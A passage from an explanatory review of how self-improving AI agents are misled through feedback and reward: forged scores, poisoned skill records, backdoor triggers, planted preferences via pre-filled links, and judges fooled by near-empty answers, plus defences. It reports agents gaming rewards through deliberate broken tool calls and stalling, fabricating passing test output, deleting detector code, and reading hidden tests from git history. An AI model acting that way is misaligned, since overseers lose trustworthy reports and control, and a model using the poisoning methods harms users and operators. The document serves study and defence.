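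The hijacked metric simulates an attacker taking over the scoring service. The optimiser still had instructions to maximise helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm. By the end of the first pass through the data, it had written a prompt containing the sentence "The evaluation metric is the sole arbiter of refusals and content boundaries." A second optimiser, Trace, produced almost the same increase, 0.45. With GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4.1, the rate started at only about 0.01 but still rose by 0.24.

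Taking control of the scoring service is hard, but any customer can type a fake score into a query. Fake scores combined with the correctness metric did as much damage as the hijacked metric, an increase of 0.48 in both cases. The correctness metric is weak, and it accounted for 0.18 of the increase seen with fake scores, without any forgery.

The increase was 0.10 in the experiment with 10% poisoned data, which is closer to what an operator would face because the other 90% of queries came from a mostly benign dataset. Each experiment ran only once, and with 300 test requests a rate near 0.2 has a sampling error of four or five percentage points either way. That error could explain the difference between 0.10 and 0.07, but it is far too small to explain the gap between −0.02 and 0.23. Zhao and colleagues did not try fake scores on GPT-5.1, so the results for newer models cover only the more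 powerful attacker.

### Marking where the query ends

In the defence in the last row of the table, the operator's software puts a tag before and after each query, so that a fake score appears inside the tags and the genuine one outside them. Nobody has to inspect or filter what customers write, so the defence can be used even when privacy rules prevent the operator from reading it. With the tags, the increase fell from 0.23 to 0.07, and the average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without an attack.

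The tags help because they give the optimiser information it previously had to guess, but they do not force it to use that information. Even with the tags, the highest harmful rate was about double the starting rate. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the formatting, and they do not report a test in which a query contains its own closing tag. Well-written software can neutralise such a tag before the optimiser reads it, much as websites neutralise code that visitors type into a form.

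That would still leave the problem that Ye and colleagues found. The role tags in their experiments were genuine and correctly placed, but the models mostly represented the text according to how it sounded. Models might likewise treat a fake score as real even if it is perfectly delimited, although nobody has measured how they represent a score inside a marked query. An attacker who knew about the tags could also write the query to explain them away, and the defence has been tested only against an attack designed before it existed.

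A boundary between trusted and untrusted text does not help when the attacker supplies the text on the trusted side. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a file of instructions instead of a system prompt. SkillOpt compares an agent's answers with reference answers, has a model propose edits based on the failures, and keeps an edited file only if it scores higher on a separate validation set. The attacker adds questions to the training data. Each question starts with a certain tag and has a meaningless phrase as its reference answer, so the optimiser marks sensible answers to it as failures.

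The model was GPT-5.6 Luna, far newer than the one in most of the prompt experiments. When 30% of 400 trivia questions had false references, all three runs produced an instruction file containing the attacker's rule. On new questions, the agent gave the meaningless phrase in all 200 cases with the tag and in none of the 200 without it. In the one run that Koh and colleagues compared with clean training, the agent answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, against 171 after clean training.

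The rule entered the file in those runs even though the validation set was entirely clean. A rule that applies only to tagged questions doesn't lower the score on untagged ones, so it can enter alongside an unrelated edit that improves the score. Clean validation did keep the rule out in a smaller run, with false references for 10 of 100 training questions. When the attacker also corrupted 5 of the 100 validation references, the rule got in, though this was a single run.

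The attack failed when the agent had to edit spreadsheets. The attacker wanted the agent to write a phrase in a particular cell, but no run kept an exact rule for doing so. The model proposing the edits had all the details but generalised them into vaguer advice, losing the exact words. Summarising prevented the attack only by luck, and an operator could easily remove that protection by asking the model to preserve details. When Koh and colleagues made such a change, the model proposed the exact rule, and in one of three runs the rule remained in the final file.

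### Judges that reward an empty answer

Most of the attacks so far misled a model that rewrites instructions. An LLM judge is also a target, because its verdict can directly become a reward. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict as a function of the material under evaluation and the context, which includes the criteria. Both are text in the same prompt, so the material can influence how the judge applies the criteria.

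An LLM judge can reward a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* how they noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model was supposed to solve problems but had begun to write only an opening such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding it. They then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the words "Thought process:". Each judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the response matched it.

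*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) reports rates for newer judges on 471 mathematics problems. The tests used 14 strings, some nearly empty and others with explicit claims to be correct.

| Judge | Test | Typical rate of false acceptance | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2025, ten near-empty answers | 66.8% on average | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2025, same answers | 14.6% on average | 53.6% |
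| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025, same answers | 12.4% on average | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | November 2026, 14 strings | 3.2% or less for 13 of the strings | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | November 2026, same strings | 0% for 12 of the strings | 1.5% |

The two sets of tests used different prompts and problems, so the table alone doesn't prove that newer judges are better. Lyu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison within the Qwen family, because they tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same prompt as the two newer ones. The older model accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, against 3.2% for Qwen3.6-35B and 1.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

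The error rate also varies widely with the input and the prompt. Qwen3.6-35B rejects nearly everything on the list but accepts a single opening brace, "{", 84.7% of the time. In the 2025 tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on at most 24% of problems in any dataset, compared with 86% under the later prompt. A low error rate therefore applies only to the judge and prompt that were tested, and an operator who changes either should measure it again.

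Several of the 14 strings are planted verdicts, which resemble forged feedback more closely than an empty answer does. They include a grader's decision copied into the answer, a fake system notice, and a claim that advanced algorithms have confirmed the result. On 90% of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small older model, accepted a bare claim that the answer was correct and provable. It accepted the claim about advanced algorithms on 61% of problems and the fake system notice on 30%. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the system notice on 0.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B never did.

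A string that the judge often wrongly accepts does no harm in training unless something produces it. Lyu and colleagues define *exposure* as the number of responses per training step, multiplied by the probability that the model writes the string and the probability that the judge accepts it. In their main experiments, a model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first string it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The string that the judge was most likely to accept came first in only 6 of those runs.

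For Qwen3.8-27B, exposure stayed below 0.17 accepted responses per step, while no string in the main experiments became established at an exposure below 1.92. These figures assume the model finds the string by chance. An outsider who can put text in front of the judge chooses the string, so the model's chance of finding it no longer matters and only the judge's error rate protects the system.

Operators can make a judge less likely to accept near-empty answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge with 20,000 extra examples of openings with no solution after them, all labelled as wrong. Its average error fell to 0.1%, and it matched GPT-4o in agreement with human graders. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped when the reference answer was enough to grade by. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B went from accepting 87.6% of the near-empty answers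 to accepting none. On open-ended questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judging an agent's work in conversation is more like grading open-ended questions than arithmetic.

### When a web page supplies the user's reaction

The judge in OpenClaw-RL has no reference answer, and it reads both users' replies and tool output. Wang and colleagues put both in the same part of the judge's prompt, with a written label that gives the role.

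Suppose the agent opens a web page that contains the sentence "Thanks, that's exactly what I needed." If the judge mistakes this for the user's reaction, the agent is rewarded for opening the page, and training makes it more likely to open similar pages. A planted correction could have a greater effect, because the judge might turn it into a hint.

Nobody seems to have tested this attack directly. It is plausible because models often represent text in a tool's output as the user's if it sounds like the user wrote it, some judges accept planted verdicts, and GPT-4.1 rewrote its instructions in response to scores that customers had typed. But these findings come from experiments with different models and tasks. A strong judge might rely on the role label and dismiss the sentence as part of the page, and nobody has published a figure for how often that would happen.

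Asking the judge several times and taking the majority, as OpenClaw-RL does, may not help much, because every vote comes from the same model reading the same planted text. In the 2025 tests, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five answers. The average error of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The test introduced step-by-step reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

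An operator can't discard all tool output, since much of it is legitimate feedback. An error message that points to a faulty line is one of the most useful corrections a coding agent can get. But the operator can process tool output separately from user messages. A program can read a command's exit code or check whether a test passed without interpreting any prose, so the judge reads only what the user wrote.

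### Memories written by a link

Companies are already trying to pass off their own text as users' preferences. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some ordinary business websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant complies, it saves the text about the company among the user's preferences and applies it weeks later, when the user asks for advice on something else.

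Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Freely available tools generate the buttons. Some of the prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

These figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. The sample consists of links from email, so it doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web.

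Microsoft lists content separation among its defences, in which the assistant distinguishes the user's instructions from outside material. That would stop an ordinary prompt injection, but this method defeats it because the outside material arrives as the user's instruction. The text comes from the user's browser and session, in the box where the user normally types, so the account and the channel are both genuine. The user did click something, but they meant to ask for a summary.

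Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead and to look through the assistant's saved memories for entries they don't recognise. Reviewing the memories lets users delete a planted preference after it has been stored, if they think to look. An assistant could block more planted preferences by refusing to save anything from a pre-filled prompt until the user has approved the exact wording in a separate window.

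### Taking the rating from a button

A more reliable defence is to collect ratings separately from the text. When a user clicks thumbs-up, the interface can send the server a structured feedback record, and the learning process takes the rating only from that record. Text such as "Score: 10" in a customer's query or praise on a web page cannot create a record or fill in its fields. This protection holds however persuasive the text is, because no model has to classify it as a rating or not.

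It covers the rating itself, but not necessarily the update. A prompt optimiser still has to read the queries to improve the instructions, and forged scores in those queries may influence what it writes. The operator can have an ordinary program compare each new prompt with the old one on genuine scores and reject any that do worse. In the experiments by Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, however, the average helpfulness score was 0.57 with fake scores in the queries and 0.61 without the attack. That gap is small for single runs, so the test would have had little to detect. The comparison would also need to measure harm, using test requests that customers cannot write.

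The separation also discards useful feedback. OpenClaw-RL can score every turn because its judge reads ordinary replies, whereas people click rating buttons only occasionally. A click can't include a written correction. An operator who wants written corrections could accept only text the user typed, not anything pasted, quoted or pre-filled, if the interface records the difference. The judge would still have to interpret the text, but the user would have written it rather than a stranger.

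Some agents operate the user's browser or desktop, so they can click the rating buttons on the screen. Text on a web page that can cause such an agent to send away a file might also cause it to click thumbs-up on its own work, and the record would show a rating from the user's account on the right answer. The rating control therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot click, such as on a separate device or in a window that the agent's software cannot operate.

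## Rated experience contributed by other users

A rating button that only the user can reach gives good evidence that a task went well, but it doesn't show which step was responsible. Agents that write their own skills have to infer this from records of past tasks. When those records come from a shared pool, anyone who can add to it can also suggest why a task went well.

SkillClaw uses sessions from its users' agents, each recording a task, the steps taken and the outcome. A language model called the evolver reads a batch of sessions along with the skill they concern, then refines the skill, creates a new one or does nothing. SkillClaw copies any accepted change to every user's agent. Trace2Skill also produces skill files. It uses some language models to find reusable solutions in successful runs and others to find missing guidance in failed runs, then merges their findings in stages.

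The success or failure label works as the reward in both systems, although neither trains on a number. The evolver uses the label to decide whether to treat the steps in a record as a method to copy or a mistake to avoid. A reinforcement learner typically needs many trials to separate the actions that led to the reward from those that merely came before it. The evolver makes this distinction by reading the record, so the lesson it draws depends heavily on the cause stated there.

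### Supplying the cause

PoisonedEvolution, the attack in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, alters task records to misstate why the tasks succeeded or failed. The attacker starts with a real spreadsheet task that succeeded, and keeps its instruction, file names and outcome. They shorten the history and insert a few lines in which some requirement blocks the work, the agent performs an action of the attacker's choosing, and the next attempt succeeds. They do the same to several other tasks, in different words, so that the records have the action in common. For Trace2Skill, they use failed tasks and make the absence of the action look like the reason for the failure.

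The attack works only if three conditions hold. The system must include the record in the evolver's input. The evolver must credit the outcome to the behaviour and judge that behaviour worth reusing, a step the paper calls attribution. The behaviour must still be in the skill's text after summarising and merging.

Attribution is the hardest to achieve. The behaviour entered the skill in all 25 trials when the records presented it as the cause of success. It entered in 8 of 25 when the researchers inserted it at a single point without that claim, and in 11 when they scattered it across records.

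The main experiment used four behaviours: sending credentials to an outside address, deleting source files, switching to the attacker's source of software packages, and disabling security checks. The researchers replaced the real targets with harmless stand-ins. With 3 hostile records in each batch of 30, the behaviour entered SkillClaw's skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. Six models were each used as the evolver in 100 trials, and the number of successful attacks ranged from 70 for GPT-5.4 to 100 for two other models.

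The researchers also varied the number of hostile records and the size of the batch, using one of the more susceptible models.

| Hostile records | Records in the batch | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

The second record produced the largest jump because SkillClaw's evolver is meant to skip weak evidence and keep what recurs. Adding 70 honest records made little difference, even though any honest session that succeeded without the inserted step was evidence that the step was unnecessary. The evolver apparently gave that evidence little weight.

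Attacks succeeded less often against Trace2Skill than against SkillClaw, in 369 of 600 trials. Most of the difference came from advice to disable security checks, which entered SkillClaw's skill in 146 of 150 trials but Trace2Skill's in only 28. Trace2Skill's failure analysts look for something whose absence explains why a task failed, and it is difficult to present a working security check as the reason a spreadsheet came out wrong. Advice to delete the source files was easier to present as a repair, and it entered Trace2Skill's skill in 124 of 150 trials.

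These rates may not reflect the risk to a live service, for two reasons. The main experiment ran without SkillClaw's two optional checks, a judge of session quality and a verifier that tests a skill before publication. Both assess quality rather than source, so a plausible record might pass them, but the study doesn't show how many would. The researchers also measured only the text of the skill and did not have an agent use it, so the rate of actual harm could be much lower than 91%.

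### Requiring independent support

The same paper includes a pilot defence that checks who supports a lesson before the system adopts it. It requires records from at least three users and three clusters of similar records. It also rejects a lesson if one source dominates the support, and penalises records with heavily overlapping text. In a test where the hostile records formed a single cluster, the defence blocked all 25 poisoned lessons. It accepted the only honest lesson tested, which was supported by five sessions from varied sources.

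One honest lesson is too few to show how much useful learning the rule would prevent. A rough calculation suggests the cost could be considerable. Suppose each of 30 sessions comes from a different user, and a useful lesson turns up in 5% of sessions. The chance that at least three sessions in the batch support it is

1 − 0.95³⁰ − 30(0.05)(0.95²⁹) − 435(0.05²)(0.95²⁸) ≈ 0.19.

The system would therefore adopt the lesson from fewer than one batch in five. It could accumulate evidence across batches and adopt the lesson later, but agents would not have the lesson until then.

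The pilot also assumed that the system knew which records supported the same lesson. In practice, a model would have to group them and could make mistakes. An attacker with three Sybil identities and three writing styles might also meet the thresholds, since three records were enough for the attack.

A bad skill could also produce evidence in its own favour. Once it reaches honest users, their agents will follow it, and the behaviour will recur in sessions from many unrelated accounts. The researchers raise this possibility but ran only one round of learning. One safeguard would be to count only sessions in which the agent worked without that skill.

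### Getting in without a contributor's account

The PoisonedEvolution attacker writes the record. Other attacks need different access, and some need less.

In *SkillJack*, the attacker must get a record into the agent's store of experience but need not be one of its regular contributors. The record presents a harmful action as routine work, for example by describing a transfer of data to an outside address as a backup. The researchers fed 65 such records to SkillX, a skill-writing system. An LLM judge flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious but only 11.4% of the skills made from them.

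Part of that fall may have occurred because the 65 records produced 264 skills, some of which may have been harmless. But labels also affected the judge's decisions. In a smaller sample, it flagged 36.7% of the skills when it saw only their content, and 10% when it also saw their innocuous names and descriptions. An operator who screens only the finished skills may therefore miss attacks that were obvious in the records.

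Deleting the records afterwards only reduced the number of test tasks on which the agent selected a skill the detectors had flagged as harmful from 10 to 8, out of 25. The skills were stored in a separate library, with nothing linking them to the records they came from. To remove them, an operator needs source labels that carry over from records to the skills made from them.

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker in BadEvolve can submit practice tasks and set the reference answers that decide whether the agent's work counts as a success. The agent produces the misleading records itself by doing these tasks, so the attacker never has to write or edit a record. One hostile instruction told the agent to add a line beginning "PROVENANCE=" to its answer whenever a table's caption contained an audit reference. The agent complied, its answers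 were otherwise correct, and the system could learn the extra line as part of a successful method.

The attacker refines the instruction on a copy of the system before submitting it. When 20 hostile tasks were added to 40 or 50 clean ones, the learned behaviour appeared in 79.6% of later tests containing the trigger, averaged over four skill-writing systems and three sets of tasks. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. These figures measure what the agent did, unlike those for PoisonedEvolution, but hostile tasks made up about 30% of the total, compared with 10% for PoisonedEvolution.

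In these tests, the reference answers were correct, so the success labels were accurate. An attacker who controls the reference answers can do more damage by having the agent's wrong answers labeled as successes. When the trigger was present, this version of the attack made an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail 54.1% of the questions about Wikipedia tables that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

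### Lessons that are right only where they were learned

Authentication is hardest in the case SkillPoison raised, where records are correct about their own tasks but misleading about others. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that review their conversations and write general rules into a memory shared with later sessions. The attacker, an ordinary user, describes unusual cases where an unusual method is the right one and adds that not using it leads to disaster.

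In one example, an agent books a flight to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. In another, a blizzard traps someone on the way to a cabin in Aspen. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before any travel booking. When a user asks for a flight to an indoor meeting in Chicago, it checks the weather first, which wastes time and money. A rule learned from medical cases, to favour the diagnosis with the worst consequences, did more harm. It led the agent to choose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain suggested chikungunya.

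Most of the attack's effect comes from the disasters. GPT-4o agents applied the attacker's rule in 10–18% of later tests, depending on the subject, when the records contained only correct cases, and in 52–72% when they also included disasters. Because the disasters are invented, a system that took outcomes from the airline's or hotel's own data, rather than from a user's story, could have rejected these records. But hurricanes do ground flights, so an attacker could collect real examples instead of inventing them.

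Sharing memory among many users might help, because the attack had little effect when only a small share of the cases the agent reviewed were hostile. It was strongest when all of them were. Stronger models did not reliably protect against it. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of an agent using GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9% to 28.6%.

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against the overgeneralisation. The attack's success rate fell to 27–46% when the agent looked for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule, and to 21–31% when several agents debated the rule. Both defences test whether a lesson applies elsewhere, which cannot be determined from its origin.

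### The refunds nobody requested

An agent can also learn a bad lesson from high ratings when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that kept its past actions and their ratings in memory. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got worse. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings and came to prefer giving refunds whatever the customer had asked.

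This was a single simulation in which language models played the customers, so it can't show how often real customers would teach an agent this habit. It is also unclear how the simulated customers scored refunds, because the rating model's prompt printed with the experiment comes from a sales test and rewards a salesperson for lying about a drone.

A more controlled test used memories the researchers wrote by hand. One recorded that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. When a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?", Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models followed the misleading memory more than 60% of the time, and never behaved this way without it. When Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, the average rate of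 bad decisions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### What an origin check would stop

An origin check on each record would reject few of these lessons.

| Case | What misleads the agent | Would an origin check reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEvolution | Edited records from a valid account | No |
| SkillJack | A record planted in the agent's experience | Only if its source has no right to contribute |
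| BadEvolve | Practice tasks from a permitted source | No |
| OEP | An ordinary user's conversations | No |
| Unrequested refunds | Sincere ratings | No |

The check would be most useful against a SkillJack record that arrives in a tampered dataset. It would not help if the attacker planted text on a page the agent reads, because the agent would write the record itself. Checking the finished skill would not help either, because the skill does come from the operator's own evolver. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* makes the same point, that provenance can be authentic without being trustworthy.

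An integrity check would stop PoisonedEvolution in its present form, because its hostile records describe steps that no agent took. If the operator ran the agents on its own servers and learned only from their logs, nobody could insert those steps afterwards. An attacker could still get the agent to actually take the steps, as BadEvolve does. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* did this using only queries, and succeeded on about 70% of triggered tasks with GPT-5.5.

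Knowing which user supplied each record is still useful, because an operator cannot otherwise require a lesson to have support from three users. Some systems pool records without keeping that information. A rule requiring independent support might catch 20 BadEvolve tasks from one account, or hold back a lesson based on a single generous refund, but nobody has tested it on either.

It would not hold the refund lesson back for long if real customers like unexpected money, because many people's sincere ratings would support the lesson, much as users' votes can favour flattery. To catch the problem, the operator would have to judge each refund by the company's policy as well as by the customer's rating.

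## Scores the agent produces or can alter itself

A company's refund policy is a better check on an agent's decisions than a customer's gratitude, but only if the agent isn't the one applying it. Many agents help produce the scores they learn from. A coding agent may write the tests for its own code, so whether the code passes depends partly on what the agent chose to test. An agent that can edit its own software may be able to change the program that calculates its score, or the logs that program reads. Even an agent with no access to the scoring can influence which of its results are scored.

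### Results that never get a score

Cursor found two cases of this while training Composer on live users. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model wrote a tool call that the software could not execute. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward.

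A simple reward scheme shows where the incentive comes from. Let a successful task earn +1 and a failed one −1, and let q be the chance of success. Attempting the task earns

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

on average, which is negative when q is below one half. A discarded example changes no weights, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0. On hard tasks, training therefore makes attempts less likely, and broken calls take over some of the probability that attempts lose. If a broken call also earns −1, attempting the task is better whenever there is any chance of success. Cursor made this change, and now includes broken calls as negative examples.

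Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for bad code if it wrote none. Clarifying questions help when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk, the reward function never began to discourage them. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

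Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users react when their work isn't done, while a simulated benchmark just records a higher score. But those reactions can correct the model only if they reach the trainer, and the pipeline was discarding the examples with broken calls. Checking each remaining record would not have helped, because they were all genuine. An operator can look for the gap by comparing how many tasks users started and how many received a score, then examining what the unscored tasks have in common.

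### When the agent can edit the scoring machinery

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), described by Zhang, Hu and colleagues in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Agents that solve more tasks are more likely to become parents of later versions, so the test result serves as a fitness score. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The language model inside the agent stayed the same.

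Some of these agents reported tests that had never run. When the model's input grew very long, it tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it invented passing output for six database tests and explained what each had supposedly verified. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, adds that this false feedback became part of the agent's context, and that the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

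The researchers then ran the DGM to fix this fault. Their software put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented calls and, once it had managed that, up to 1 more for actually using tools.

In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 by legitimate means. The changes in its lineage included deleting invented tool results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite an instruction not to change the markers that the detector looked for, it had removed the code that wrote them.

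Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they observed more gaming when the functions were visible. Hiding the checker was not enough, because it relied on a log written by code that the agent could edit. Signing the score with a key the agent did not hold would not have helped either, because the genuine checker had correctly calculated the score from a doctored log. The log needs the same protection as the checker. For example, a program outside the agent could record each tool call. The researchers found the deletion because the archive keeps every change to an agent's code, and this kind of provenance is much easier to read than a change in weights.

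Later systems differ in how much of the scoring they let agents change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite even the procedure it uses to improve itself. But in the main experiments, a fixed outer program evaluates the agents and selects the parents. The agents never see the final test tasks, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it is trained on.

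Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, ran that system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on small programming exercises. The agent received each exercise without the hidden tests or the reference solution, but both were still in the history kept by git, the version-control software. In some preliminary runs, Sonnet 4.5 retrieved them with a standard command. The original DGM had the same flaw, although the older models in the published experiments may not have exploited it. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the fix, which removes the history from the agent's workspace. A *sealed evaluation* is a test that the agent being judged cannot write, read or alter, and this leak shows that old copies of the test must be kept from the agent too.

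*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The rationale is that agents can outgrow a fixed test or learn to exploit its biases. But the system promotes a new evaluator only after comparing it with ground truth that does not depend on any evaluator, so it still needs some outside evidence.

### Why a learner cannot correct its own rewards

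Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that even a very clever learner cannot, in general, notice false rewards and discount them. In their model, every situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only an observed reward, which may be corrupted differently in each situation. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

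The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Wherever the true reward is r in one world, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. Since the robot can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards over t steps therefore add up to t across the two worlds, so any gain in one is matched by an equal loss in the other. The robot might decide that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but in the mirror world the cake reward is the false one. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the amount by which a learner falls short of the best possible behaviour. They show that any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

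This theorem allows every conceivable kind of corruption, which is harsher than reality. But Everitt and colleagues also construct cases with at most two corrupt situations in which a learner that tries to infer the true rewards still does almost as badly as possible. Limiting the corruption is therefore not enough, and the learner also needs to observe the same reward from more than one situation.

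For example, suppose a coding agent works on two servers, A and B. Each server's software scores work as 0 or 1, and at most one server misreports. If each server scores only its own work, and A reports 0 while B reports 1, there are three possibilities:

- Both reports are right, and the true scores are 0 for A and 1 for B.
- A is misreporting, and both deserve 1.
- B is misreporting, and both deserve 0.

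Now suppose each server scores the work on both, and both report 0 for A and 1 for B. Any other pair of true scores would mean that both servers had misreported, so the agent can accept these. If the servers disagreed, the agent would need a third to decide between them. More generally, if at most q sources are corrupt, a learner can recover the true reward by majority vote among more than 2q of them. It can also recover the true reward from a single source known to be safe. The limit q has to come from knowledge about the sources because the agent can't infer it from the rewards; five servers that share a faulty scoring program, for example, could all report the same wrong score.

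### Judging one action while taking another

Extra sources help less when the agent's own action corrupts the feedback about that action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It takes one and asks the supervisor to judge the other. Training then uses that judgment to adjust the probability of the judged action.

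Suppose a coding agent can either repair a bug, which its supervisor values at 1, or edit the scoring script, which the supervisor values at 0. The edit adds 5 to the score the agent receives at that step. If the agent edits the script with probability p, the average scores are as follows.

| Action being judged | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval | Decoupled approval, if the edit raises only its own score |
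|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | 1 | 1 + 5p | 1 |
| Edit the scoring script | 5 | 5p | 5p |

In ordinary training, editing the script always earns the bonus, so the edit scores 4 points higher than the repair. Under decoupled approval, the agent still receives the bonus whenever it edits the script, but the question at that step may be about either action. The bonus therefore raises the average score of both actions by 5p, and the repair stays 1 point ahead whatever p is. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that in policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, corruption that adds the same amount regardless of the question does not change the expected update.

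The last column breaks that assumption. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the score specifically for questions about itself. In this example, such an edit scores higher than the repair when p exceeds 0.2. An agent that seldom tampers would still learn to stop, but one that already tampers often would learn to tamper more. The researchers suspect, but did not prove, that a similar guarantee holds more widely when such actions are rare.

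The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change it by moving the blocks. The table gives the results for one task, using the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
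| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The supervisor scores each action on its long-term merit, so training optimizes only one step ahead and does not reward the agent for setting up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to avoid the penalty by shifting each block a little at a time.

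The results average only two runs per method, and the supervisor was a program already trained on the true rewards. A human would find the task harder, because they would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results. An ordinary thumbs-up is not decoupled, since it judges what the agent has just done. Asking for approval before each action gives similar protection, as Uesato and colleagues explain, because the action cannot corrupt a verdict already given. However, the agent then has to wait for a person at every step.

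### Ten rounds of rewriting the work and the tests

An agent that writes its own tests can get a misleading score without tampering with anything. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this by having language models write programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests. Over ten rounds, the model read the code, the test results and any other feedback, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. To measure real performance, the researchers ran the final program through 30 full games that the model never saw. These games were played under different conditions from those the model knew. For instance, the game sometimes repeated the program's previous move.

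Seven models wrote programs for five games each. All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random in the hidden games. GPT-5.5's program for Pong had a perfect self-score of 1.00 but scored −21 in the hidden games, the lowest possible.

Some programs never learned to play, and others lost the ability in a later rewrite. In one run on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its tests passed at a rate near 1.00 throughout. Tests can pass on a flawed program without any intent to cheat. If the model is wrong about how the ball moves, it may build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, so the tests pass anyway.

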